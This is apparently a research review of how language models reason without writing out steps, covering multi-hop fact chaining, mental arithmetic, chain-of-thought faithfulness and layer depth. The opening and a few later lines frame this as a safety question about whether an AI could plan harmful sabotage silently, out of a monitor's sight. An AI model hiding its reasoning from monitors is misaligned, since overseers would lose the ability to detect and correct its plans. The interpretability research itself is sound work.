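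Balesni and colleagues study these limits because they might matter for safety. If models can't chain even two facts silently, a complicated harmful plan would probably require written reasoning that a monitor could read. Recent results make this less reassuring. Accuracy on two-step questions rose from under 10% in GPT-4 to 60% in Gemini 3 Pro, which is about a year old, and newer models may do better. A commenter on Greenblatt's post also points out that the facts an AI would need for sabotage are more closely associated than Tesla's age and the periodic table, so tests on unrelated facts may understate how much a model can plan silently.

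### What it takes to learn longer chains

A small model can learn to answer four-step questions without writing out the intermediate steps if it is trained on enough examples. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture, which has 12 layers, from random starting weights. They invented 500 people connected by 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". The training data stated every fact and included a sample of questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" They tested the model on questions it had not seen.

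The table shows the smallest training set with which the model passed 80% accuracy, and compares it with the number of questions that the invented world allows:

| Steps | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% | 94.6% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% | 100% |

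The two-step figure is an upper limit because the team didn't try a smaller training set. With half the number of training questions shown in the table, accuracy was 4.9% on three-step questions and 6.3% on four-step questions.

Yao and colleagues conclude that the amount of training data needed grows exponentially with the number of steps. Three chain lengths are weak evidence for an exact growth law, but the increase is clearly steep. Longer chains did, however, require training on a smaller share of the possible questions. The four-step model answered new questions perfectly after training on only one in eight of the possible questions, so it must have learned a general method instead of a list of answers.

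The team attributes the amount of training data needed to the number of ways to combine relations. When the first two relations were the same in every four-step question, 20,000 training questions were enough. But fixing those relations also makes a shortcut possible. If every question begins with the instructor's teacher, for instance, the model can memorise who that is for each of the 100 people it might be asked about, and treat two steps as one.

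The model also needed far fewer four-step questions, 100,000 instead of 2 million, when it trained on two-step questions first, then three-step, then four-step ones. Mixing the same shorter questions in from the start helped much less. The large amount of data needed is therefore partly due to how the model was trained, and a developer who wanted more silent reasoning could probably reduce it.

The trained four-step model did the lookups one after another. The researchers replaced the activation at the last position before the answer with one from a question that differed in only one intermediate person. Changing the first person had its strongest effect in layer 1, changing the second had an effect mainly in layers 2 and 3, and later people in the chain mattered in progressively deeper layers.

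### Does depth have to grow with the number of steps?

If each lookup takes at least one layer, longer chains need deeper models. The team varied the number of layers in a smaller invented world, where guessing would be right about 2% of the time:

| Steps | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

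Longer chains needed more layers, but the two-layer model still answered a quarter of the four-step questions correctly. That is far more than guessing would achieve, so the model must have learned a partial method that doesn't use a layer for each step.

Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on depth. In their questions, the relations come first and the person's name comes near the end. A model processes text from left to right, so its processing of the relations cannot depend on the name. The name and everything after it take up only four tokens, and anything the model has computed about the relations must reach those four positions through attention.

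The proof bounds how much information can reach the four positions. Let L be the number of layers, H the number of attention heads (units that each fetch information from earlier positions) in a layer, d the length of the vector and p the number of bits in each of its numbers. Each head brings at most one vector to each of the four positions, so the total is at most 4LHdp bits.

This has to be enough to identify the overall effect of the relations, because otherwise the model would confuse two chains that lead to different people. The number of distinct effects can grow exponentially with the number of steps k, even with only two relations. One relation might move everyone one place round a circle, while the other removes whoever is at a marked place. Different orders of the two then remove different people. At least (3/2)^k such effects exist, and telling them apart takes more than k/2 bits.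 Setting 4LHdp to at least k/2 gives:

`L ≥ k / (8pdH)`

The depth a fixed-width model needs therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps. The proof assumes that the name doesn't affect which positions the attention heads attend to. The team considers this assumption reasonable but could not prove the result without it.

The bound is extremely weak for realistic chains. GPT-2 small has d = 768 and H = 12, so with 16-bit numbers the denominator is about 1.2 million, and the formula requires a second layer only for chains of more than 1.2 million steps. The bound therefore can't explain why a two-layer model struggles with three-step chains.

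A second argument makes no assumption about attention but relies on a standard conjecture in complexity theory. If the conjecture is true, no fixed number of layers can handle chains of every length for every set of relations. The argument does not establish how fast the number of layers must grow with the length of the chain. Some sets of relations allow shortcuts. For example, a model that has learned who everyone's paternal grandfather is can find the father of someone's father in one lookup.

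Neither argument explains why current models fail at four steps. A 12-layer model learned to do four with enough training, and large models have many more layers. Current models seem more likely to fail because they have had too little training in combining facts without writing out the steps, and because they identify the bridge concept too late to use the layers that store the second fact.

### Answers that appear before the bridge concept

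Pretrained models don't always show the order that Yao and colleagues found. Liu and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B on questions of two to four steps, using only those it answered correctly. They copied activations from different layers into a separate prompt and had the model describe their contents in words.

On two-step questions, the bridge concept became readable before the answer, as expected, at layer 4.6 on average compared with layer 10.1. On four-step questions, the answer became readable first, at layer 4.2, and the first bridge concept followed at layer 5.6. In GPT-J, an older model, the answer to four-step questions still came after the first bridge concept on this measure, though it answered only 42 of them correctly.

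Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many loosely related facts at once and later layers select from them. The right answer may be among the first things the model recalls and can act as a kind of intuition. Their interventions suggest that this early recall matters more in weaker models and on longer questions.

Shortcuts, meaning direct associations between the question and the answer, could also produce this pattern. Llama 3 8B answered about a third of the four-step questions correctly, whereas much stronger models were near chance on Greenblatt's four-step questions, which combine unrelated facts. Many of Llama's correct answers may therefore come from shortcuts, and these would make up a large share of the data in an analysis limited to correct answers. Swapping the bridge concepts in these questions would help test this, because an answer that comes from a shortcut should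 stay the same.

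## Mental arithmetic

To work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, a model has to find 21, then 42, then 49. The training data is unlikely to link this exact sum directly to its answer, as it may for a factual question. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave the sum to Opus 4.5, which answered it correctly, and used the J-lens to look for the three numbers at the last position before the answer.

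The numbers 21, 42 and 49 did not appear in the first third of the model. They then rose together in the lens's ranking until they separated at around layer 71, on a scale where 100 is the full depth. The number 21 reached the top first, 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 reached it only in the final layers. Activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, showed that the same depths affected the answer.

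This is good evidence that the model computes the results in order. It is weaker evidence that the J-space carries them, because patching usually replaces whole activations, not just the J-space part. The team's swaps of number words had also failed at normal strength.

Mental arithmetic seems to use some of the workspace's capacity. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues had the model copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2 in its head. As it wrote "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". They then asked it to think about citrus fruits at the same time. When words from one task were in the lens's top ten at a token, words from the other were also there only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control that paired readings from separate prompts. When the model instead had two topics to think about, such as fruits and farm animals, words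 from both appeared together about as often as in the control. The answer to the calculation came near the top of the lens in 95% of trials when the calculation was the only mental task, and in 72% when the model had both tasks.

### How little of the model a short sum needs

A model could add 4 and 17 as soon as it has read both numbers, and store 21 at that position for later. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested whether models need such early work. They used Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, and sums of two or three numbers between 0 and 100 that it had to answer immediately. They then restricted the flow of information in three stages:

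1. In the first 15 layers, no position receives information about the numbers at other positions.
2. In the next two layers, the last position can read from all the others, which can read only from themselves.
3. In the remaining 15 layers, the last position can also read only from itself.

All positions can still read a marker at the start of the text, because removing access to it ruins performance.

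The first stage is the hardest to arrange. When the researchers simply stopped positions from reading each other in the early layers, the model got every sum wrong, probably because these layers also work out what kind of task it is. So they replaced each activation with an average over many sums of the same form:

`h̃_t = E[ h_t | the token at position t ]`

In 42 + 20 − 15, for example, the activation at "20" becomes the average activation at "20" over many sums of the form a + 20 − b. This average preserves the information that 20 is the second number in a sum of this form, but contains no information about 42 or 15.

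The table shows the intact models' accuracy and how many of their correctly answered sums the restricted models also got right. Llama 3.1 8B is a later version of the same model.

| Sum | Llama 3, intact | Llama 3, still right | Llama 3.1, intact | Llama 3.1, still right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| A + B − C | 93.2% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 97.4% |
| A − B + C | 29.6% | 31.2% | 97.7% | 96.7% |
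| A − B − C | 74.8% | 99.5% | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| A + B | 96.2% | 85.4% | 95.3% | 77.1% |
| A − B | 89.9% | 98.7% | 51.8% | 88.9% |
| A × B | 93.7% | 71.0% | 73.7% | 50.3% |
| A ÷ B | 96.6% | 88.7% | 81.4% | 77.9% |

The restricted Llama 3 also handled simple wordings such as "The sum of A and B is". The intact model solved over 99% of the short word problems about cookies and of the one-line Python programs, but the restricted model kept at most 2% of those correct answers on either task. The result therefore applies to bare sums, not to arithmetic in general.

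### Late computation, not shallow computation

The early layers must prepare each number and identify the task. The calculation comes later and is concentrated at one position, and the answer becomes clearly readable only around layer 24. Half of the layers can do without the other numbers in the sum, but this does not show that arithmetic is shallow.

The transfer also needs few attention heads. Mamidanna and colleagues removed 59 of the 64 heads in the two transfer layers, and the model kept 95.5% accuracy on A + B + C. Three of the important heads each read mainly from one of the three numbers.

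The intact Llama 3 depends on the same transfer as the restricted model. When the researchers stopped its last position from reading the others in layer 15 alone, accuracy dropped sharply on every type of sum. This is more direct evidence than the restricted model's success, because a restricted model can succeed even if the intact model works differently, as the network with two routes in He and Wu's experiments showed. The intact Llama 3 may also compute some partial results at earlier positions.

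These experiments show where the model moves the numbers, but not whether many circuits can then read them, so they can't show whether arithmetic uses the workspace.

### Intermediate results at the last position

Mamidanna and colleagues see their result as evidence that models don't add A and B at one position and then add C at a later one. A model could still do both additions at the last position, in successive layers, as Opus 4.5 seems to.

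Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory or Reasoning?*, looked for such steps in Qwen2.5 14B, a 48-layer model. They copied an activation from a sum such as 3 + (6 − 2) into one made only of zeros, such as 0 + (0 − 0), and checked which number the model gave. An activation that holds the intermediate result should produce 4, and one that holds the final result should produce 7.

The values of the original numbers became hard to recover at those numbers' positions after about layer 30. Intermediate and final results became readable at the last position from about layer 31. For one group of expressions, the intermediate result then became harder to read as the final result became clearer, which suggests that the model converted the intermediate result into the final one. Other expressions followed different patterns, so the model may not solve every expression this way.

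To test whether the final result depends on the intermediate ones, the researchers disabled attention heads in sums of the form (a − b) + (c − d). They chose the heads that mattered most to the MLP block in layer 33, where the two differences mainly appear, or in layer 36, where the final result starts to appear. The table shows how often each number could be recovered:

| Heads disabled | a − b | c − d | Final result |
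|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 36% | 81% |
| Top 16 for layer 33 | 35% | 33% | 27% |
| Top 32 for layer 33 | 27% | 21% | 26% |
| Top 32 for layer 36 | 47% | 42% | 21% |

Li and colleagues conclude that layer 36 needs the differences from layer 33. The last row supports the idea that these steps happen in order, because the final result can fail while both differences remain intact. The second row is harder to explain, because disabling 16 heads barely affected c − d and only moderately affected a − b, yet the final result collapsed. Those heads probably carry something else that the last step needs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of losing the differences.

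The heads involved also differed by operation. One helped with multiplication and, to a lesser extent, division. Another moved numbers to the last position for addition and subtraction but did not help with multiplication or division. This looks more like a set of specialised circuits than one general calculator, even if some circuits exchange intermediate results.

### A shortcut that skips the intermediate result

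Some sums can be done without working out intermediate results. Suppose a = 6 − 4, b = a − 1 and c = b + 5. A model can find c without calculating a or b by combining the numbers with their signs as written, 6 − 4 − 1 + 5 = 6. If b = 9 − a instead, this method fails because subtracting a reverses the signs of the 6 and the 4. The right answer is 9 − 6 + 4 + 5 = 12, but a model that keeps the signs as written gets 6 − 4 + 9 + 5 = 16.

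*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found that training determines which method a model learns. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch on problems of up to five steps. All arithmetic was modulo 23, so results wrapped round to stay between 0 and 22.

When the lines always came in the order of the calculation, the model learned to work step by step. It solved every new problem of up to five steps, 99% of those with six and nearly 90% of those with seven. Patching showed that intermediate results appeared at the end of each line, in progressively deeper layers. Each line had six tokens, and when the researchers let each token attend to only the last six, the model could no longer solve the problems. Accuracy recovered quickly once tokens could also attend to the previous line's result.

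When the researchers shuffled the lines during training, the model learned the shortcut. The table shows that model's accuracy on problems in the normal order, grouped by how many lines subtract a variable. Random guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

| Steps | None | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 83% | 35% | – | – |
| 4 | 100% | 33% | 8% | 12% | – |
| 5 | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

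Lin and colleagues call this the "Variable as Subtrahend Plight" (a subtrahend is the quantity being subtracted). The order of the lines in the test made little difference. On five-step problems, accuracy was 43% in normal order, 38% in reverse order and 37% in random order. So training on shuffled lines caused the problem, but the errors were triggered by subtracting variables rather than by reordering the test lines.

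The step-by-step model's accuracy varied only slightly with the number of subtracted variables, so subtracting a variable isn't inherently too hard for a small model. However, that model had an easier task, because each variable came from the line before and it never had to search for one.

The same weakness appeared in four large models from 2024. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when two lines subtracted a variable. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables, so the number of steps was not the main obstacle. This suggests that the models use a shortcut, but the researchers measured only their answers, not their activations.

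More training can reduce the problem. A larger, pretrained GPT-2 model trained on 500,000 different five-step templates solved 44–47% of the hardest five-step problems, depending on the order of the lines. Lin and colleagues still consider the problem a basic flaw, but the improvement suggests that models can partly learn to handle subtracted variables.

The shortcut can't explain the Opus 4.5 result. In (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, stringing the numbers together would give 4 + 17 × 2 + 7 = 45, but the lens showed 21 and 42 on the way to 49. Two sums of similar length, both done silently, can therefore differ in whether they have an intermediate result that a monitor could read or a researcher could edit.

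### Many narrow rules

In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", so even a single addition may not follow the method that people learn at school. Each heuristic works for a limited range of inputs, and no single algorithm covers all inputs, according to Mamidanna and colleagues' summary of the research. Li and colleagues report that about 1.5% of the neurons in each important layer produce the answer together by recognising patterns.

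For example, one group of neurons might make answers between 60 and 70 more likely, and another might do the same for answers that end in 2. Together they select 62, though neither group can add. Nikankin and colleagues studied only sums with two numbers, so their account covers individual operations but does not explain how a model links several of them.

### Removing the weights behind memorised text

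If a model's arithmetic relies on narrow rules, it might get worse when the model loses weights that only a few inputs use. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, removed such weights from OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data.

The method relies on curvature, which measures how sharply a model's prediction error rises when a weight changes. Suppose one part of a weight matrix has a curvature of 100 for one passage in 10,000 and zero for the rest, while another part has a curvature of 1 for every passage. Their average curvatures are 0.01 and 1. Parts used for only a few memorised passages therefore have low average curvature, even though those passages depend on them heavily.

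To find these parts, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each weight matrix W, they recorded the activations a that entered it and the gradients g at its output, which show how changes there affect the error. They then computed two matrices:

`A = E[ a aᵀ ]` and `G = E[ g gᵀ ]`

The eigenvectors of these matrices are directions that describe the typical inputs and gradients. Each pair, u_i from G and v_j from A, defines one component of W. The component's size is u_iᵀ W v_j, and its estimated curvature is λ_i μ_j, the product of their eigenvalues. The researchers kept the components with the highest curvature until they had 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They did this only in the MLP blocks of three later layers, 23 to 25.

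| Type of task | Share of original accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Maths with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

Arithmetic performance fell more than factual recall, while logical reasoning was almost unaffected. This makes it harder to treat arithmetic as a form of reasoning, because arithmetic depended on the kind of narrowly used weights that also store facts and quotations.

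As with the fourteen tasks, answer format might explain part of the difference. But the pattern also appeared within MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Accuracy on its maths questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while accuracy on its computer science questions barely changed, from 26.1% to 26.3%.

In one GSM8K problem, three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep, and both versions of the model wrote exactly the same steps to find these numbers. The original model then added them correctly to get 260, while the edited model added the same three numbers and got 220. Not all of the edited model's answers stayed this close to the original's, so this example may isolate the arithmetic error unusually well.

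Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorised individual sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and arithmetic would be a kind of memory only if the first is correct.

The ordered steps in Opus 4.5 are compatible with either explanation. A model could use narrow circuits to turn 4 + 17 into 21, and the workspace to pass 21 to the circuit that doubles it. Evidence from GSM8K fits this division. Written steps made Sonnet 4.5 more robust to J-space ablation, but they didn't correct OLMo's sheep calculation, where the addition itself had failed. This comparison involves two very different models and two kinds of damage, so it only suggests that some parts of a calculation may be automatic and others not.

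### When a model that writes its steps finds the answer

A model that shows its working might already have solved the problem silently and be writing the steps only because the user expects them. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tested this on nine open models from 2024 with 3 to 34 billion parameters. (CoT stands for chain of thought.)

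A typical problem was A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?. Each prompt included three worked examples, and the models wrote out the steps and solved nearly all the problems. The researchers trained linear probes at each layer and token position to read the values of A and B from the activations. The training and test problems had no equations in common, so the probes couldn't succeed by memorising sums.

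Before Qwen2.5 7B started writing, the best probe identified B in 50.5% of problems and A in 17.9%. Both figures reached 100% while it was writing. Across the nine models, the figure for A before writing ranged from 17.8% to 26.0%. It was exactly 17.8% for several models, which suggests that their probes were only guessing the most common digit. The values usually became readable a few tokens before the model wrote them.

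The order of the equations made little difference. Even when the problem gave A = 2 + 3 first and B = 1 + A second, the best probe recovered the value of B in only 21.6% of problems before the model began writing. The model also didn't appear to work out everything it could, since the probes never reliably recovered the results of equations that the answer didn't need.

Patching supported the same conclusion. Kudo and colleagues replaced activations with those from a problem with different numbers. Replacing activations in the written steps often changed the final answer, but replacing those in the original question rarely did. Each step depended mostly on the last place the model had written the value that step needed. For example, "A = 1 + 5" depended mostly on "B = 5".

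In Qwen2.5 7B, replacing the activations at "B = 2 + 3" in the question had almost no effect on the value of B that the model later wrote. So the model seems to have computed B again, even though a probe could sometimes read B from the activations there. As with the label "Spanish", the information was present but did not determine the output.

Llama 3.1 8B added three numbers correctly 99.8% of the time when it had to answer immediately. But when it could write out its steps, the best probe found the value of A in only 26.0% of problems before the model started writing. Although the two sets of problems differ in form, the comparison suggests that a model may not do a calculation until it writes out the steps, even if it could do a similar one without writing any.

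Kudo and colleagues conclude that the written steps faithfully reflect how the models reach their answers, at least on these problems. This may not hold for questions that need no working. Kudo and colleagues cite research by Kyle Cox in which a probe could predict the final answer to sports questions before the written reasoning began, but predicted poorly on a logic task that required several steps.

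## How many layers easy and hard questions use

Findings differ on whether language models use more of their layers on hard questions than on easy ones, which researchers call adaptive depth. They might, because a model that works out 21, then 42, then 49 without writing them down has to do each step in a later layer than the one before. Two studies from 2025 looked for adaptive depth in open models and did not find it, but a more controlled study from 2026 found some. The teams counted different things as using a layer, which explains much of the disagreement.

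### Ways to measure depth

An ordinary language model runs every layer for every token, however easy the token is. It can therefore use few layers only in the sense that the other layers change little, which researchers can check in several ways.

The simplest method is to compare the length of the vector that a layer adds with the length of the residual stream at that point. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports this comparison for Llama 3.1 70B. The relative size of the additions dropped sharply near the middle of the model and rose again only in the last few layers. The direction of the additions changed at the same place. Just before the middle, layers mostly added vectors that pointed against the residual stream, which erases information. After the middle, the added vectors mostly pointed the same way as the stream, which strengthens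 what is already there.

The size of a layer's addition is a poor guide to its importance, though. The residual stream gets longer as layers add to it, so an addition of length 2 is 20% of a stream of length 10 but only 5% of one of length 40. Small components can also have large effects. For example, the J-space is small but strongly affects what a model reports.

A more direct test is to skip a layer, so that its input passes on unchanged, and see what happens further up. If layer l normally adds f_l, and adds g_l when layer s is missing, the effect of s on l is:

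`‖f_l − g_l‖ / ‖f_l‖`

Csordás and colleagues skipped individual layers of Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much this changed what each later layer did, with 0 meaning no change. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had a weak effect on the layers above it, yet second-half layers mattered about as much as earlier ones for predicting the next token. When the team skipped them only at earlier tokens, the processing of later tokens barely changed. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the current prediction and produces few results for other layers to build on. This test can understate a layer's role if other layers compensate when it is skipped.

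Researchers can also look for the layer at which a prediction settles. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, apply the logit lens at every layer and compare the resulting probabilities p_l with the final ones, p_L. Their distance D, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two match. A token's settling depth is the first layer at which the distance falls to 0.5 or less:

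`c = min { l : D(p_L, p_l) ≤ 0.5 }`

The logit lens may fail to decode an answer that the model already represents in another form. The formula also counts only the first crossing, so it misses cases where the prediction comes close to the final one, moves away and then returns.

The last measure summarises many layers in one number. Csordás and colleagues give each layer an importance e_l, such as the effect of skipping it, and take the weighted average of the layer numbers:

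`d = Σ l·e_l / Σ e_l`

They call this the depth score. In a made-up model with four layers, it works like this:

| Pattern of use | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Depth score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly early layers | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Mostly late layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.0 |
| The same as the first row, doubled | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Middle layers only | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
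| First and last layers only | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

For the top row, the calculation is (1×4 + 2×3 + 3×2 + 4×1) / 10 = 2.0. The score rises when the work moves to later layers. It stays the same when every layer matters twice as much. A task that uses the middle of the model can also get the same score as one that uses only the two ends.

### No extra depth for harder problems

Csordás and colleagues calculated depth scores for problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems graded by difficulty, and MQuAKE, a set of factual questions with a known number of hops. The scores did not rise with difficulty or with the number of hops. The researchers used 20 random examples at each level, so they could have missed a small increase.

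They also tested when the model stops needing each part of a question by replacing the activation at one token with an uninformative average, layer by layer. In a simple arithmetic problem, every number mattered until about the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, and none mattered after that. They argue that if the model worked step by step, its later layers should still need the numbers used in later steps.

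Csordás and colleagues confirmed across 132 open models that deeper models perform better, so they asked what the extra layers do. They trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, from those of Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has 28. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. This suggests that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more, smaller steps, though they tested only one pair of models.

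Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the comparison to three tasks of very different difficulty: choosing a sensible ending for a short passage (HellaSwag), school maths (GSM8K) and a hard maths contest for high school students (AIME 2024). They defined effective depth in three ways:

- the layer at which additions switch from erasing to strengthening;
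- the layer at which the distance from the final prediction falls below half its maximum;
- the layer at which the five most likely tokens first overlap the final five by more than 0.3.

The table gives results for a 64-layer model and for a version of it trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length in writing.

| Model | Measure | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
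| Qwen2.5 32B | Switch to strengthening | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Distance halved | 60 | 57 | 59 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Top five overlap | 61 | 59 | 60 |
| Long-reasoning version | Switch to strengthening | 42 | 42 | 46 |
| Long-reasoning version | Distance halved | 58 | 55 | 57 |
| Long-reasoning version | Top five overlap | 61 | 58 | 58 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that a model's effective depth hardly depends on how hard the question is, and that training a model to reason at length does not increase it. Models trained this way probably do better because they write out more of their reasoning.

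The differences between tasks are small and inconsistent. In Qwen2.5 32B, the switch to strengthening came three layers later on GSM8K than on HellaSwag, but the prediction settled two or three layers earlier. Estimates of one model's effective depth on a single task also ranged from layer 46 to layer 59, depending on the measure. A 1.5B model's prediction seemed to settle at layer 1 on GSM8K but at layers 20 and 24 on the other two tasks, and the GSM8K result is plainly an artefact. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

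### Steps taken at the last token

The arithmetic result has another explanation. Mamidanna and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B can move all the numbers in a sum to the last position by about its middle layer. Erasing the original numbers would not reveal any later steps the model does at that position.

The steps that Li and colleagues found in Qwen2.5 14B came well into the second half of the model, where Csordás and colleagues think mostly refinement happens. The depth scores that Csordás and colleagues use may not reflect such steps, because they count only a layer's effect on later tokens. A model could take one step at the last position for an easy question and three for a hard one, and both questions would get the same score.

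The halfway division does not hold for every model either. Csordás and colleagues found that in Qwen3 32B, the early layers work largely independently, and the model starts combining information from different tokens only around layer 40.

### What averages over many tokens hide

A written solution to a hard problem contains many easy tokens. Suppose every token in an easy answer settles at layer 40, while a hard answer has 1,000 tokens, of which 10 settle at layer 60 and the rest at layer 40. The averages are 40 and 40.2, even though ten tokens in the hard answer needed 20 more layers.

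Chen and colleagues saw this kind of mixture in GPT-OSS 120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI with 36 layers. The model's predictions of words such as "and" and "is" often settled in fairly shallow layers. Its predictions of the answer and of tokens after a plus or equals sign settled in late layers. When one answer, "13", came up again, it settled in earlier layers than it had the first time.

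One study measures effort by the proportion of tokens for which the model's prediction settles only in roughly the last 15% of layers. Telling the model to reason harder raised its accuracy but lowered this proportion, probably because the extra text contained many easy tokens. On one AIME problem, 19.0% of a correct answer's 3,725 tokens settled late, compared with 13.9% of an incorrect answer's 27,724 tokens. The correct answer therefore used more depth by proportion but less in total, with about 700 late-settling tokens compared with 3,900.

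The correlation between the proportion of late tokens and accuracy also depends on how the distance between distributions is measured. On AIME 2025, it was 0.87 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and −0.70 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it would be risky to treat the proportion as a general measure of how hard a model is working.

### Predictable words settle early

Differences between single tokens are easier to interpret. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used the tuned lens to find the layer at which the word a model eventually predicts is first ranked top. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, this happened around layer 5 on average for words such as "the", and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives.

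Pythia also used fewer layers for the easier parts of answers to factual questions. When an answer had three tokens, as "New York City" does, the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Once the model has written "New York", "City" is easy to predict.

Some of this early success may be luck. In the first layer of Pythia, more than 75% of the top guesses were among the ten most common tokens, and the model later replaced almost 80% of those guesses. "The" may therefore reach the top early because it is the default guess, before the model has computed whether it fits. Gupta and colleagues also recorded the last time each word rose to the top and found a similar ordering, which reduces this worry. However, the tuned lens can still show results before the model has computed them.

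Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, treat a model as a network of connections instead of using lenses, and ask how many connections the model needs to reproduce its own prediction. Starting from the last token in the last layer, they repeatedly add the connection that contributes the largest vector relative to the others feeding the same point. At each size, they switch off all other connections and compare the output with that of the full model.

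Across ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, about 0.1% of the connections were enough to recover the most likely word. About 80% of these connections came from early and early-middle layers. Matching the full range of probabilities took many more connections, increasingly from later layers.

Predictions tended to need more connections when the model was less certain, but the correlation averaged only 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Common words tended to need fewer connections than rare ones, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.45. The method itself may partly produce the link with uncertainty. When the model gives one word a probability of 99%, a small set of connections can reproduce the output almost perfectly by favouring that word, but when the probability is spread over fifty words, the connections have to get all fifty probabilities roughly right.

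Kervadec and colleagues measure how many connections a prediction needs, not how many layers. One prediction could use twice as many connections as another within the same layers. Their results are evidence that models use less computation on easy words, but only indirect evidence that this computation happens in earlier layers.

### Longer chains in a controlled task

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, used short stories about family relations to vary difficulty and little else. In a two-hop story, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the model has to complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". The longest stories in the main test have ten hops. Each answer is one token, so there is no long text to average over.

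The researchers tested models from several open families, with up to 14 billion parameters. When they applied the logit lens to the last token, words for family relations became likely about two-thirds of the way through the layers in every model. In some of the larger models, including Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier on short stories than on long ones. Smaller models showed little difference, but they also answered poorly, so they may have had no working method that could use more or fewer layers.

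The final layers sometimes made answers worse. Phi-4-Reasoning, a 14B model from Microsoft, got up to 50% of the ten-hop questions right at intermediate layers but only 10% at the last layer, where it often predicted a fill-in-the-blank line instead of an answer. A measure based on distance from the final prediction would count the correct answer as unsettled.

The team also traced how information moves through the model by changing one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", and copying activations from the original story into the changed one. If copying the activation at the changed word restores the original answer, the information has not yet moved to later tokens. If copying the activation at the last token restores it, the information has already reached that token.

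In longer stories, information generally left the changed word in an earlier layer. Curth and colleagues conclude that models use more layers to combine information as chains get longer. The information also reached the last token earlier, but this effect disappeared in stories with a greater variety of relations. Curth and colleagues used at most 30 stories for each combination of model and length, so the finer patterns are uncertain.

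This helps explain why earlier studies found no effect of difficulty on depth. A model that starts combining information in earlier layers uses more layers, but their average position may be lower, so the depth score could fall as the task gets harder. Curth and colleagues suggest that Hu and colleagues missed such effects because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged their measures over many tokens.

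### How training changes the use of depth

Models can learn to adjust the number of layers they use to a question's difficulty more clearly than most pretrained models do. The small GPT-2 model that Yao and colleagues trained from scratch did so on questions about chains of people. Csordás and colleagues likewise found that small models trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps. When they instead fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic, its use of layers mostly changed only marginally.

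Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on the family stories in two ways. The first updated every weight. The second used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, here only in the attention blocks.

| | LoRA | All weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| New stories of familiar length | Solved | Solved |
| Stories of 11–15 hops | Solved without loss | Worse |
| General language ability | Kept | Lost |
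| Layer at which the answer appears | Similar for all lengths | Later for longer stories, mainly in larger models |
| Layers that combine information | More for longer stories | More for longer stories, and more overall |

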